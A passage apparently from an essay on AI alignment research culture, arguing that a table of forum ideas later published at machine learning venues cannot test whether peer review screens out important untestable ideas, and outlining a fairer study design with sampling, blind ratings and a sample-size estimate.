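The table is not evidence for or against the claim that important ideas fail to get through, because it includes only ideas that a venue accepted in some version. Its six successes could come from ten important ideas on the forums or from six hundred. The table also covers only machine learning venues, so it leaves out updateless decision theory, even though philosophers published a peer-reviewed descendant of it in 2020. "Morality is scary" would be missing whether reviewers had rejected it unfairly, rejected it for good reason or never received it.

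### What a fair test would need

The charge predicts that venues accept important ideas less often when researchers can't yet test or prove them. Testing this prediction requires a list of ideas that somebody drew up without knowing what became of them. A workable study might go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of substantial forum posts from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2020. Include posts with low karma, because karma reflects the forum's own tastes.
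2. Remove the authors' names and ask machine learning researchers, philosophers and forum regulars to rate each idea's importance. Ask them separately whether anyone could have tested or proved it at the time.
3. Find out whether the author ever submitted a version, where, and why reviewers rejected it. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, but authors would have to supply most of this information.
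4. Compare ideas with similar ratings for importance, some testable and some not.

Asking about submissions would distinguish ideas that reviewers rejected from ideas that were never submitted, and would also show where an employer had forbidden publication. The study would have to be fairly large. If venues eventually accepted 30% of the testable ideas and 15% of the others, researchers would need about 120 ideas of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

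The importance ratings would be the weakest part. People who think alignment is mostly an engineering problem will rate the list differently from people who share Dai's worries, and raters may recognise famous posts. Reporting the results separately for each group of raters would help. If untestable ideas do worse even when machine learning researchers rated them important, the charge that the field's norms screen out important ideas becomes much harder to dismiss.

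Conference organisers could test the claim about rewards more directly. With the authors' permission, they could send each of a few hundred conceptual papers to two sets of reviewers, adding a small experiment irrelevant to the main claim to one copy. If the copies with experiments scored higher on average, reviewers would be rewarding the presence of data regardless of what it supports.

Neither study would test Dai's argument, which depends on how leaders behave. To test it, someone would have to record which unsolved problems a company knew about before each major release and whether the company waited.
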